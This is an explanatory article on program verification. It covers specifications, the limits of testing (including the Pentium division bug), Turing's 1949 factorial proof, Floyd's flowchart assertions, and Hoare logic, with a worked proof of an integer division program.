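# Proving programs correct: partial and total correctness, Hoare logic, and the limits of proof for software and neural networks

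## What it means to prove a program correct

To prove a program correct is to show by logic that it meets a precise statement of its purpose on every input that the statement permits. Programmers more often test a program by running it on some inputs and checking the results, whereas a proof starts from the program's text. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which gave the field much of its method, began from the premise that all the consequences of running a program follow, in principle, from its text by deduction. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea of proving programs correct to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1949 and a 1967 paper in which Robert Floyd rediscovered it.

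### States and specifications

A simple program is a list of commands that change the values of variables. The values of all the variables at one moment make up the state. As *Background reading on Hoare Logic* (Gordon, 2016) describes it, a user sets some variables to the values of interest, which gives an initial state. Running the program transforms that state into a final one, and the user reads the answer from the variables there. In real software the state also includes the computer's memory and the processor's registers, but running a program still transforms an initial state into a final one.

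The following program divides a whole number x by a whole number y:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)
```

The sign := means "becomes", so r := x copies the value of x into r. The while command tests its condition and, if it is true, runs the commands in brackets and tests again. It stops the first time the condition is false. The program therefore subtracts y from r until r is less than y, and q counts the subtractions. This is a slow way to divide large numbers, and Hoare calls it "trivial but inefficient", but the program has become a standard example. Floyd closed his 1967 paper with a version of it, and Hoare and Gordon both use it.

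With x = 17 and y = 5 the run goes like this:

| Moment | r | q | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17 | 0 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 12 | 1 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 7 | 2 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | no |

The program stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2, and indeed 17 = 2 + 5 × 3.

To prove anything about the program, one must first write down what it should do. The tool for this is the assertion, a logical statement about the state that belongs to a particular point in the program. "r < y" is an assertion, true at the end of the run above and false at the start. A specification usually consists of two assertions. The precondition lays down what one may assume of the state before the program runs, and the postcondition what the program promises of the state afterwards. For division they are:

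- precondition: x ≥ 0 and y > 0
- postcondition: x = r + y × q and 0 ≤ r < y

Each part of this specification is needed. Without r < y, a program could stop after its first line and still satisfy the equation, since 17 = 17 + 5 × 0. Without the equation, it could set r and q to zero and ignore x. If y were 0, the loop would subtract zero forever, and non-termination needs separate treatment. The need for x ≥ 0 is less obvious. Gordon's version of the specification has no precondition and requires only r < y and the equation, and he remarks that the program meets it even when x is negative. With x = −3 and y = 5, the loop never starts and r ends as −3. This meets Gordon's specification, since −3 < 5 and −3 = −3 + 5 × 0, but few people would accept −3 as a remainder.

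The commands x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0 also satisfy the postcondition without dividing the original x by the original y, because the postcondition refers to the final values of x and y, which a program may overwrite. The usual remedy is to name the initial values with variables that appear only in the assertions. Gordon calls these logical, auxiliary or ghost variables and uses them to specify a program that swaps two values. The division program never assigns to x or y, so the simpler form is enough here.

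A specification fixes the result but not the method, so someone who only uses a program need not know which method it uses. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) gives a much faster division program that meets the same specification. It doubles a copy of the divisor until the copy exceeds x, then repeatedly halves the copy back to its original size, subtracting it from r whenever it fits. For 17 and 5, the copy grows from 5 to 10 to 20. On the way back, the program subtracts 10, which leaves 7, and then 5, which leaves 2. The quotient is again 3.

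### Tests and proofs

The trace above is a test showing that the program is right for 17 and 5. If x and y are 64-bit numbers, the usual size on a modern processor, each can take 2⁶⁴ values, so there are about 2¹²⁸ pairs, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each trying a billion pairs a second, would take about ten trillion years to try them all. The slow program can take too long to finish even one test. With x = 2⁶⁴ − 1 and y = 1, it goes through the loop 2⁶⁴ − 1 times, which would take over five centuries at a billion passes a second.

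Dijkstra made the same kind of count for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, performing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. (In *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower rate and put it at 30,000.) The circuit would therefore perform almost none of the possible multiplications in its working life.

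Dijkstra argues that a multiplication circuit must be right for every pair of numbers, even though it will multiply only a few of them, because nobody knows in advance which few. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" reasons about the product without knowing the two numbers, which is valid only if the circuit is right for any two numbers. He also argues that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly pᴺ. A program with a thousand components, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. The formula treats the components as independent, which they seldom are, but it shows why moderate confidence in each part gives little confidence in a large program.

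From this Dijkstra drew his best-known remark, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a function with a small finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function of one byte takes 256 runs. Most programs that matter have too many possible inputs to test them all, so the tester has to sample.

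A division fault in Intel's Pentium processor showed in 1994 how badly a sample of test inputs can mislead. The processor looked up successive digits of the quotient in a table, and five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, found that the fault made about one in nine billion random double-precision divisions inaccurate. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, but replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

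Pratt explains why testers can overlook such a fault. A careful test plan exercises every part of a design that the designers think a computation can reach. If they wrongly believe that no computation reaches certain cells, they write no test for those cells. Random inputs do better here because they don't depend on the designers' beliefs. By Pratt's figures, about 75 minutes of continuous random division would be enough to expect an error, so testing could have caught this bug before the chip went on sale. Intel's own tests did catch it in May 1994, but the Pentium had been on the market since the previous year. Intel blamed a faulty script. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors of a faulty chip, instead attributes the bug to the table's mathematical definition, which left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless.

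Intel has since used proof for some of this work. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) date the company's focus on formally verifying arithmetic circuits to the Pentium bug. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report that their team made formal verification the main check on the part of the chip that executes instructions and stopped coverage-driven testing of that part altogether.

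A proof doesn't have to check every input separately, because it works with the letters x, y, r and q instead of particular numbers. In every row of the table above, x = r + y × q. A few lines of algebra show that one pass through the loop preserves this equation whatever the numbers are, and that fact makes up most of the proof of the division program.

Several other techniques lie near proof, and the word "verified" can refer to more than one of them:

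- Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and gives knowledge of those inputs.
- Type checking confirms, before any run, that each operation receives the right kind of data, but it would accept the division program just as readily if q went up by 2 on every pass.
- Exhaustive model checking explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach, and so covers all cases for as long as the states remain few enough to explore.
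- Proof derives the postcondition from the precondition and the program text by rules of logic, and can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

### Who does the proving

In the early papers, people wrote proofs by hand. Hoare's formal proof for the division program takes twelve lines, each with a justification, and he calls it "excessively tedious". Dijkstra's proof of a two-line search loop was so long that he sympathised with his readers, writing that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well". Such tedious work leads to mistakes. Pratt says that checking by hand has negative value, since people who believe they have proved an algorithm correct see little reason to recheck it by machine. That is surely too harsh as a general rule, because a paper proof often explains why a program works, but it is a fair warning against relying on one for a processor.

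An automatic solver searches for a proof in place of a person. Given a logical formula, it tries to determine whether any values of the variables make the formula true. To prove that a formula holds for all values, one gives the solver its negation; if no values make the negation true, the original formula is a theorem. One such formula for the division program is that if y ≤ r and x = r + y × q, then x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1). The solver finds that no values of the four variables make this formula false. A solver can save people a great deal of work, but it can also run for hours without an answer, and solvers are large, intricate programs that may have bugs of their own.

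Leonardo de Moura created Z3, a solver that helped Microsoft find thousands of defects. But it was too fragile for proofs about whole programs, according to a talk published by Lean (2026), because small edits to the code could break the proof. In 2013 de Moura began work on Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

A proof assistant is software in which people write proofs in a formal language and the computer checks them. A small core, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of the logic. The rest of the system helps produce those steps, partly through tactics, which are small programs that search for a piece of a proof. According to Lean's language reference, a tactic must give the kernel a complete proof of whatever it finds, so a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. The kernel applies the same check whether the argument came from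 a person, a solver or an AI system. Users must still trust the kernel itself, but Lean's logic is simple enough that several outsiders have written their own kernels. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

A recent theorem proved in Lean has the same form as the division specification. A general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a C compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the system then proved a theorem about it. The theorem covers every sequence of bytes, every compression level and every limit on output size. Its precondition is that the data fit within the limit, and its postcondition is that compressing and then decompressing the data returns exactly the original. No finite set of tests could establish this, because there are infinitely many sequences of bytes.

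The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input, or to follow the format that other zlib programs read. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The tests give some evidence about size and format, so they are worth keeping.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Dijkstra's readers objected that real computers lack the perfect arithmetic of his proofs, and he agreed. His faster division program needs exact whole numbers up to 2x. Suppose it runs with x = 2⁶⁴ − 1 and y = 1 on a 64-bit machine where a number that grows too large wraps round to zero. The program doubles its copy of the divisor until it reaches 2⁶³. The next doubling should give 2⁶⁴, but the machine gives 0. Further doubling still gives 0, which never exceeds x, so the program runs forever. The proof contains no error, but the machine breaks one of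 its assumptions. The slow program never handles a number larger than x, so it would be safe from this particular fault. Hoare likewise stated that results proved by his method hold only if the implementation of the language obeys the axioms used in the proof.

When someone announces a proof that a program is correct, it helps to ask exactly what the proof establishes, about which program and under which precondition. It also helps to ask what the proof relies on in the specification, the description of the machine and whatever checked the steps.

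## Turing's 1949 proof and Floyd's flowcharts

Alan Turing gave what is probably the first proof of this kind in a three-page paper, "Checking a Large Routine". "Routine" was then a common word for a program. He presented the paper at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC, one of the first computers to hold its program in memory. The talk took place on 24 June 1949, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*.

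Turing asked how anyone could check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right", as Apt and Olderog (2019) quote him in *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic*. He began his answer with a long addition:

```
  1374
  5906
  6719
  4337
  7768
 -----
  3974    last digits of the column totals
 2213     carries
 -----
 26104
```

Given only the five numbers and the result, a checker must verify the whole sum in one go, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. The two extra lines remove that dependence. The hundreds column, for example, adds up to 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, so the 9 goes in the upper line and the 2 goes in the lower line, one place to the left. The checker can confirm each column total separately and then add the two lines.

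Turing wanted programmers to divide their routines in the same way. The programmer, who knows why the routine ought to work, writes down assertions about the states that the machine can reach. The checker compares the first and last assertions with the claim for the whole routine, and confirms that every step leads from one assertion to the next. The checker must also confirm that the routine ends, using one further assertion that the programmer supplies. Bowen remarks in *The Impact of Alan Turing* that these instructions would fit into a modern paper on program proof, except that the checker would now most likely be software.

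### The factorial routine

Turing's example computes n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. He drew it as a flow diagram, because in 1949 there was no programming notation that he could expect his audience to know. In the notation of the division program it looks like this:

```
A:  r := 1; u := 1
B:  v := u
C:  if r ≥ n then stop (point D, with the answer in v)
    s := 1
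E:  u := u + v
F:  if s < r then (s := s + 1; go to E)
    r := r + 1; go to B
```

The capital letters mark the points where Turing made assertions. His diagram has one more point, G, between E and F, where the machine stores the next value of s in advance.

Since (r + 1)! = (r + 1) × r!, a program that has computed r! can get (r + 1)! by adding r more copies of r! to it. The variable v keeps a copy of r!, u holds the running sum, and s counts the additions. For n = 4, u starts at 1 and becomes 2, then 4 and 6, then 12, 18 and 24. The inner loop, between E and F, does the additions, and the outer loop adds 1 to r and returns to B.

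Turing set out his assertions in a table that gave the contents of each storage location at each point. F. L. Morris and C. B. Jones published a corrected text of his paper in 1984, most of which Leroy reproduces, and they added the bounds on r and s that the proof needs. In present-day notation the assertions are:

| Point | u | v | Bounds | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | | | n ≥ 1 | 6 |
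| B | r! | | r ≤ n | 5 |
| C | r! | r! | r ≤ n | 4 |
| E | s × r! | r! | s ≤ r < n | 3 |
| F | (s + 1) × r! | r! | s ≤ r < n | 1 |
| D (stop) | | n! | | 0 |

The number k, which is 2 at G, belongs to the argument that the routine stops.

At E, u is s × r! and v is r!. The step from E to F adds v to u, giving s × r! + r! = (s + 1) × r!, which is the entry for u at F. Nothing else changes, so the other entries carry over. The checker doesn't need to know how control reached E or how many times it has been there before.

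From F the program can go two ways. If s < r, it raises s by one and returns to E. There u, which was (s + 1) × r! for the old s, is s × r! for the new one, as the table requires. Otherwise s must equal r, because s ≤ r, so u is (r + 1) × r!, or (r + 1)!. Raising r by one then gives the entry for B. Turing himself worked through the easier step from B to C. He told the checker to take the columns of the table "in any order and quite independently", as in the addition.

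The bounds matter most at the end, when the routine stops with r ≥ n and the checker has to conclude from v = r! that v = n!. This follows only if r ≤ n as well. Turing mentions "restrictions on the quantities s, r", but his table has none, and Morris and Jones point out that its format left little room for an inequality. They also noticed that the routine seems to compute 0! correctly, although the assertions don't prove it. With n = 0, the program stops at once with v = 1, which is right, but r is then 1, so r ≤ n is false.

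Turing claimed that the whole routine, if started with n in storage line 29, stops with n! in line 31, provided that n! is less than 2⁴⁰. He added that he had ignored this proviso, so his proof is for an ideal machine with room for any number. On a 40-bit machine, the result holds only up to n = 14, because 14! is about 87 billion but 15! exceeds 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion.

Turing didn't name the machine. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, argues that it was probably the Manchester Mark 1, which had 40-bit words and was already running in the laboratory where Turing was deputy director. Wiedijk reconstructed the routine in that machine's code, using seven of its 32 operation codes, and wrote an emulator to run it.

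### Why the routine stops

All these assertions could be true of a routine that ran forever. To rule that out, Turing asked the programmer for a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops. He thought a pure mathematician would naturally choose an ordinal, in this case (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k. Ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity, and ω is the first infinite one. To compare two ordinals of this form, one compares n − r first, then r − s if those are equal, and k only if those are equal too, as in alphabetical order.

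A sequence of such ordinals cannot decrease forever. The difference n − r is a whole number, so it can decrease only finitely many times. While n − r stays the same, r − s can decrease only finitely many times, and while both stay the same, k can decrease only finitely many times.

Turing also offered a "less highbrow" version, the integer 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k. On a machine with 40-bit numbers, n − r, r − s and k are all smaller than 2⁴⁰, so they act as the three digits of a number in base 2⁴⁰, and a fall in one digit outweighs any rise in the digits after it. The step from B to C changes only k, from 5 to 4. The step from F back to E raises k from 1 to 3 but lowers r − s by one, which subtracts 2⁴⁰. The step from F to B lowers n − r by one, which subtracts 2⁸⁰. The integer falls at every step and is never negative, so the routine can take only finitely many steps.

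The step from C to E needs a convention that Turing left unstated. When the inner loop ends, s equals r, so after r increases by one, r − s is 1. Between C and E the program resets s to 1, and r − s becomes r − 1. When r is 3 or more, this is an increase, and n − r doesn't fall at that step to offset it. Counting s as 1 already at B and C, where the program no longer uses the old value, moves the increase to the step from F to B, where the decrease of 2⁸⁰ more than offsets it.

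Turing noted that the programmer could also choose the decreasing quantity to give an upper bound on the running time. His own integer gives a very loose bound, since for n = 10 it starts at about 10²⁵, while the routine takes 156 steps from point to point.

### The corrected text and a machine-checked version

According to the Turing Archive, the 1949 conference report contained several transcription errors, which Morris and Jones set out to correct. Bowen attributes "minor errors in the detail" to Turing himself. Such errors are particularly damaging in a paper like this. Turing used an old sign for the factorial, a vertical stroke and a line under the number. If a printer omits those strokes, r! becomes r, which makes a true assertion false.

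Some of the difficulties came from Turing's notation rather than the printing. The box at G in his diagram reads s′ = s + 1, where the dash marks the value at the end of the box. But in his table, s keeps its old value until control returns to E, and only the storage location holds s + 1. Morris and Jones say the convention was not "happily chosen". They conjecture that Turing drew the diagram only for the talk, and that in practice the programmer would have given the checker the table and the actual code, marked with letters.

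Scholars disagree about how much of the modern method the paper contains. Wiedijk credits Turing with showing how to use invariants, whereas Apt and Olderog find assertions and a single termination function for the whole program, but no loop invariants and no separate termination function for each loop. A loop invariant is an assertion that holds before a loop starts and after each pass through it. Apt and Olderog's description is more exact. Turing's assertion at E is true at the start of every pass through the inner loop, so it functions as an invariant, but he gave it no special status and left out its bounds.

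In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre supplies what they find missing. He wrote the routine for Why3, a tool that turns an annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to automatic provers. His outer loop has the invariant 0 ≤ r ≤ n and u = r!, and the decreasing quantity n − r. The inner loop has the invariant 1 ≤ s ≤ r + 1 and u = s × r!, and the decreasing quantity r − s. Because each loop has its own decreasing quantity, resetting s does not break the proof of termination. Filliâtre also starts r at 0, where Turing started it at 1, so his proof covers 0!. But he uses unbounded integers, and so ignores the 2⁴⁰ proviso as Turing did.

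### Flow diagrams before and after Turing

In the discussion after the talk, the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing's term "inductive variable". He said that induction meant a form of proof to most mathematicians, while the process that von Neumann and Turing called induction was often mere repetition "without logical connection". The mathematician Max Newman suggested "recursive variable", but Turing stood by his term. He was right to do so for this routine, because the assertion at E for one value of s is used to prove it for the next.

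Hartree's remark shows that Turing shared some of his vocabulary with John von Neumann. In a 1947 report, Herman Goldstine and von Neumann described how to plan programs with flow diagrams. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) lists these diagrams under 1946. They included assertion boxes, which perform no operation and only record a relation that holds at that point. Turing went further by having a checker test every assertion against the next and then test separately that the routine ends. Nobody has established a direct link between the boxes and Turing's table. *The early search for tractable ways of reasoning about programs* (Jones, 2003) argues that people have reasoned about programs for as long as they have written them, and that the hard part was finding manageable methods.

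In 1966 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur proposed one such method, which used "general snapshots" to argue that a program was correct. These are comments in the program text that describe the variables whenever a run reaches that point. The following year Robert Floyd published a more formal method in "Assigning Meanings to Programs".

### Floyd's condition on each edge

Floyd treated a flowchart as a set of commands joined by arrows, or edges, and attached an assertion to every edge. Turing's table mostly gave explicit values for storage locations, whereas Floyd allowed any statement relating the variables, so he could write r ≤ n directly. He then required that if control enters a command along an edge whose assertion is true at that moment, and later leaves the command, it must leave along an edge whose assertion is true when it does so.

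For each sort of command this condition becomes a logical formula, now called a verification condition. In Leroy's notation:

- For a test of b, with P on the edge that enters it, P and b together must imply the assertion on the "yes" edge, and P and not-b must imply the assertion on the "no" edge.
- Where two edges meet, the assertion on each of them must imply the assertion on the edge that leaves.
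- For an assignment x := e, with P before it and Q after it, the formula is (∃x₀. x = e[x←x₀] ∧ P[x←x₀]) ⇒ Q. The notation [x←x₀] means "with x₀ in place of x". In words, if some old value x₀ satisfied P, and e computed from x₀ gives the present x, then Q must hold.

Floyd's first example adds up the numbers a₁ to aₙ, where n is at least 1:

```
i := 1; S := 0;
while i ≤ n do (S := S + aᵢ; i := i + 1)
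```

The assertion on the edge entering the test is that i ≤ n + 1 and S = a₁ + … + aᵢ₋₁. It is true at the start, when i is 1 and S is 0, the sum of no numbers. If the test succeeds, i ≤ n. The first assignment adds aᵢ to an old value S₀ = a₁ + … + aᵢ₋₁, so S becomes a₁ + … + aᵢ. The second replaces an old value i₀ with i₀ + 1. In terms of the new i, S is again a₁ + … + aᵢ₋₁, and since i₀ was at most n, i is at most n + 1. If the test fails, i > n. Since i ≤ n + 1 as well, i must be n + 1, so S is the sum of all n numbers.

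These separate checks are enough, by induction on the number of commands executed. Before the first command, control is on the entry edge, whose assertion is true by the precondition. If the assertion on the current edge is true after some number of commands, the condition on the next command ensures that the assertion on the next edge is also true. So the assertion on the current edge holds throughout every run. If control reaches the exit, the postcondition holds, because it is the assertion on the exit edge.

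The induction doesn't show that control ever reaches the exit. To prove that it does, Floyd generalised Turing's decreasing quantity. He assigned each edge a function of the variables, with values in an ordered set that has no infinite decreasing sequence, and required the value to decrease at every step. In his division example, the values are pairs: the dividend minus the quotient, and a small number that depends on the edge, much like Turing's k.

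A programmer doesn't have to annotate every edge. In the version of the theorem in *Correct by construction* (2018), assertions appear only at chosen labels, and there is one verification condition for each path from one label to the next. If every loop contains a label, the number of these paths is finite. Floyd had noticed that the assertion before a command determines the strongest assertion that one can prove after it, which a computer can work out. He proposed that the programmer tag only the entrances and one edge in each innermost loop. A "verifying program" would then take the place of Turing's checker, filling in the other assertions and trying to prove the formulas by "mechanical theorem-proving techniques".

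A rule that specifies which assertions may stand before and after a command also defines what the command means, without reference to any particular computer or compiler. Floyd's title, "Assigning Meanings to Programs", refers to this use of the conditions. Leroy dates the birth of formal semantics, the mathematical study of what programs mean, to this observation.

### How much the later work owed to Turing

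Turing seems to have done little more with the method. In his programmers' handbook for the next Manchester machine, he suggested that examining the contents of the store could amount to a formal proof of a routine. But the notation he had in mind worked only for straight sequences of instructions without repetition, and he dropped the subject because "no entirely satisfactory system has yet been worked out". He still advised programmers to write down one or two statements about the machine's state at well-chosen points.

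Bowen writes that others essentially ignored the 1949 paper during the 1950s and that its ideas reappeared independently in the 1960s. The Dutch computer scientist Aad van Wijngaarden attended the Cambridge conference, but Bowen finds no great influence on his research at the time and sees evidence of influence only in the 1960s. Blikle (2019) writes in *A Denotational Engineering of Programming Languages* that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever found out whether Floyd knew the paper. Floyd disclaimed originality for his modes of proof and traced them to ideas of Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. He thought they might have appeared first in an unpublished paper by Gorn.

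Floyd's influence on later work is much clearer. In 1969 Hoare replaced the flowchart conditions with rules for program text, and he called his treatment "essentially due to Floyd". Much later, in *Tony Hoare on the Turing Centenary*, he described his whole career as the development of Turing's method. This credits Turing with the idea, but it doesn't show that his paper reached anyone in the 1960s. More recently, *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) draws directly on the 1949 paper's assertions and separate termination argument, along with other work by Turing, to set design goals for verifying numerical programs.

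In *On Correct Program Technology*, Schwartz (1977) put the number of papers on proving programs correct at between 400 and 700. He found Floyd's inductive assertions, and Hoare's variant of them, the most convenient of the many formalisms in these papers. But a practical technology had been slow to develop, and Schwartz thought the main obstacle was economic.

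## Hoare logic: the rules and a worked proof

Floyd attached his assertions to the arrows of a flowchart. In 1969 Tony Hoare gave rules, now called Hoare logic, that apply directly to the text programmers write. There is one rule for each way of building a larger command from smaller ones. A proof therefore has the same structure as the program, so the proof for a loop contains a proof for its body.

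### The Hoare triple

The rules prove statements of the form {P} C {Q}, where P is a precondition, C a program and Q a postcondition. Such a triple is true if, whenever C starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, the final state satisfies Q. Hoare wrote P {Q} R, where Q is the program. Later authors moved the braces to the assertions, which makes the assertions look like comments, as Cousot (1990) explains in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*. This change also lets a programmer insert further assertions anywhere in the program text.

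Some examples, mostly from Gordon, show what the definition covers:

- {x = 1} x := x + 1 {x = 2} is true.
- {x = a ∧ y = b} x := y; y := x {x = b ∧ y = a}, where ∧ means "and", is a failed attempt to swap two values. The first command destroys the old x, so both variables end as b.
- {P} C {true} is true for every P and C, because every state satisfies the assertion "true".
- {true} while true do skip {Q} is true for every Q. The command skip does nothing, so the loop never finishes and there is no final state to violate Q.

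The last example shows that a triple expresses only partial correctness, which allows runs that never finish.

### The five rules

In the table, ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". As in Floyd's conditions, Q[x←e] is Q with e in place of x.

| Rule | From | conclude | because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {Q[x←e]} x := e {Q} | afterwards x has the value that e had before |
| Sequence | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} | C₂ starts in the state where C₁ ends |
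| Conditional | {P ∧ b} C₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬b} C₂ {Q} | {P} if b then C₁ else C₂ {Q} | C₁ runs only if b is true, and C₂ only if b is false |
| Consequence | P ⇒ P′, {P′} C {Q′} and Q′ ⇒ Q | {P} C {Q} | assuming more or promising less cannot make a true triple false |
| While | {I ∧ b} C {I} | {I} while b do C {I ∧ ¬b} | if one pass preserves I, so does any number, and the loop ends only when b is false |

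The assertion I in the while rule is the loop invariant. The assignment rule has no premises, so it is an axiom, or more precisely a pattern for infinitely many axioms, one for each choice of x, e and Q. Hoare's 1969 paper has no rule for conditionals. According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic*, Lauer proposed that rule in 1971, and the assignment axiom had already appeared in James King's doctoral thesis.

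### Why the assignment axiom works backwards

The assignment axiom substitutes into the precondition. Many people expect the substitution to go into the postcondition, and Gordon lists two plausible but wrong axioms of that kind. The first replaces e by x in the precondition to get the postcondition. With it we could prove {x = 0} x := 1 {x = 0}, because "x = 0" contains no 1 to replace. The second replaces x by e, and with it we could prove {x = 0} x := 1 {1 = 0}.

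The correct axiom for x := e starts from the postcondition, which concerns the new value of x. That value is e computed in the old state, so replacing x with e in the postcondition gives the condition that must hold before the assignment. If r < 10 must hold after r := r − 5, then r − 5 < 10 must hold before it, which means r < 15.

Floyd's condition works forwards, so it needs the extra variable x₀ for the old value that the assignment overwrites. Gordon notes that the two versions are equivalent and that Floyd's is harder to use.

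The axiom is valid only if evaluating e has no side effects. Suppose a language had an expression that set y to 1 and then returned 2. If this expression were assigned to x, the axiom would give the precondition y = 0 for the postcondition y = 0, because the postcondition does not mention x. But y would end as 1. Hoare excluded such side effects, although many real languages allow them. Gordon cites work by G. Ligler, who found six ways the axiom fails for Algol 60.

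### Aliasing

The axiom also assumes that different names refer to different memory cells. Two names for the same cell are called aliases, and arrays are the simplest case. If we treat a[i] as an ordinary variable, we can use the axiom to prove {a[j] = 0} a[i] := 1 {a[j] = 0}, because "a[i]" doesn't occur in "a[j] = 0". This result is false when i and j are equal.

A stranger example, which Apt and Olderog take from J. W. de Bakker, is the command a[a[2]] := 1, which can fail to make a[a[2]] equal to 1. Suppose a[1] and a[2] both hold 2. The command sets a[2] to 1, so a[a[2]] now refers to a[1], which is still 2.

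The usual repair, which Gordon credits to Hoare, treats the whole array as one variable. The command a[i] := e replaces a with an array that holds e at position i and matches the old one elsewhere. For the postcondition a[j] = 0 after a[i] := 1, the precondition becomes "if j = i then 1 = 0, and otherwise a[j] = 0". This simplifies to the correct condition, j ≠ i and a[j] = 0. Pointers create the same problem across all of memory, and separation logic, a later extension of Hoare's system, deals with it.

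Gordon's attempts at a rule for counting loops show how easily a plausible rule can be wrong. In his language, a loop that counts from a higher number up to a lower one does nothing, but his first rule let him prove that "for y := 3 until 1 do x := y + 1" changes x from 3 to 2. He added a condition on the bounds, but could still derive 2 = 1 from a loop whose body changed the counter. His final version forbids the body from assigning to the counter or to any variable in the bounds.

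### The proof of the division program

Hoare's proof for the division program appears below in modern notation. I stands for the invariant x = r + y × q, and "body" stands for r := r − y; q := q + 1.

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true ⇒ x = x + y × 0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y × 0} r := x {x = r + y × 0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = r + y × 0} q := 0 {I} | assignment |
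| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y × 0} | consequence, 1 and 2 |
| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {I} | sequence, 4 and 3 |
| 6 | I ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1)} r := r − y {x = r + y × (q + 1)} | assignment |
| 8 | {x = r + y × (q + 1)} q := q + 1 {I} | assignment |
| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1)} body {I} | sequence, 7 and 8 |
| 10 | {I ∧ y ≤ r} body {I} | consequence, 6 and 9 |
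| 11 | {I} while y ≤ r do body {I ∧ ¬(y ≤ r)} | while, 10 |
| 12 | {true} the whole program {I ∧ ¬(y ≤ r)} | sequence, 5 and 11 |

Since ¬(y ≤ r) means r < y, the last line promises that x = r + y × q and r < y.

Lines 7 and 8 are easiest to find by starting from I at the end of the body and working backwards. Substituting q + 1 for q in the invariant gives x = r + y × (q + 1). Substituting r − y for r then gives x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1). The right-hand side multiplies out to r − y + y × q + y, which equals r + y × q, so the invariant implies this equation. Only lines 1 and 6 need arithmetic. The other ten follow from the form of the program once someone has chosen I.

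Line 6 mentions the loop test because Hoare allowed only non-negative numbers, for which (r − y) + y = r requires y ≤ r. With ordinary integers, line 6 is true without the test, but r could then be negative at the end. The full specification of division also requires r ≥ 0, which we can prove by adding it to the invariant. This condition holds before the loop if x ≥ 0, and each pass preserves it because y ≤ r implies r − y ≥ 0.

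The proof never uses the precondition y > 0. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, and the triple is still true because there is no final state. Hoare therefore called the property he had proved a necessary but not sufficient condition for the program's correctness.

### Invariants that fail

The postcondition of the division program has two parts, and it suggests the invariant. One part, r < y, holds when the loop ends, so the loop must preserve the other. Other candidate invariants fail in different ways. In the examples below, all variables are non-negative, as in Hoare's version.

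The assertion r ≤ x is an invariant, since the program only subtracts from r. The while rule then gives r ≤ x and r < y at the end, but these don't imply x = r + y × q, so the invariant is too weak to prove the result.

An invariant can also be true but too weak to prove with the while rule. If y > 0, then q ≤ x holds before and after every pass. But q ≤ x and y ≤ r do not together imply q + 1 ≤ x, so the premise of the rule fails. Adding the equation x = r + y × q to the invariant fixes this, because when r and y are both at least 1, the equation implies that x is at least 1 + q. The stronger invariant is easier to prove because the proof can assume more at the start of each pass.

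A false assertion fails either at the start of the loop or after a pass through its body, and in either case the rules do not yield a false theorem. Each pass preserves the equation x = r + y × q + 1, because the body changes the value of neither side, but the equation is false at the start, where it would require x = x + 1. The assertion r = x − q is true at the start, but one pass with x = 17 and y = 5 leaves r at 12 and x − q at 16.

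A proof can therefore fail because the program is wrong or the invariant is false. It can also fail when the program is correct and the invariant is true but too weak.

### Weakest preconditions

Working backwards from the postcondition can become a calculation. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined the weakest precondition wp(C, Q). It is true of exactly those initial states from which C is certain to finish in a state satisfying Q. Hoare's preconditions only have to be sufficient, and they leave termination open. Dijkstra's are necessary as well as sufficient, and they include termination. For commands without loops, one computes them as follows:

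- wp(x := e, Q) = Q[x←e]
- wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q))
- wp(if b then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(C₁, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(C₂, Q))

Dijkstra's own conditional was more general. It could have any number of branches, each with a condition called a guard, and if several guards were true, the machine could run any one of those branches.

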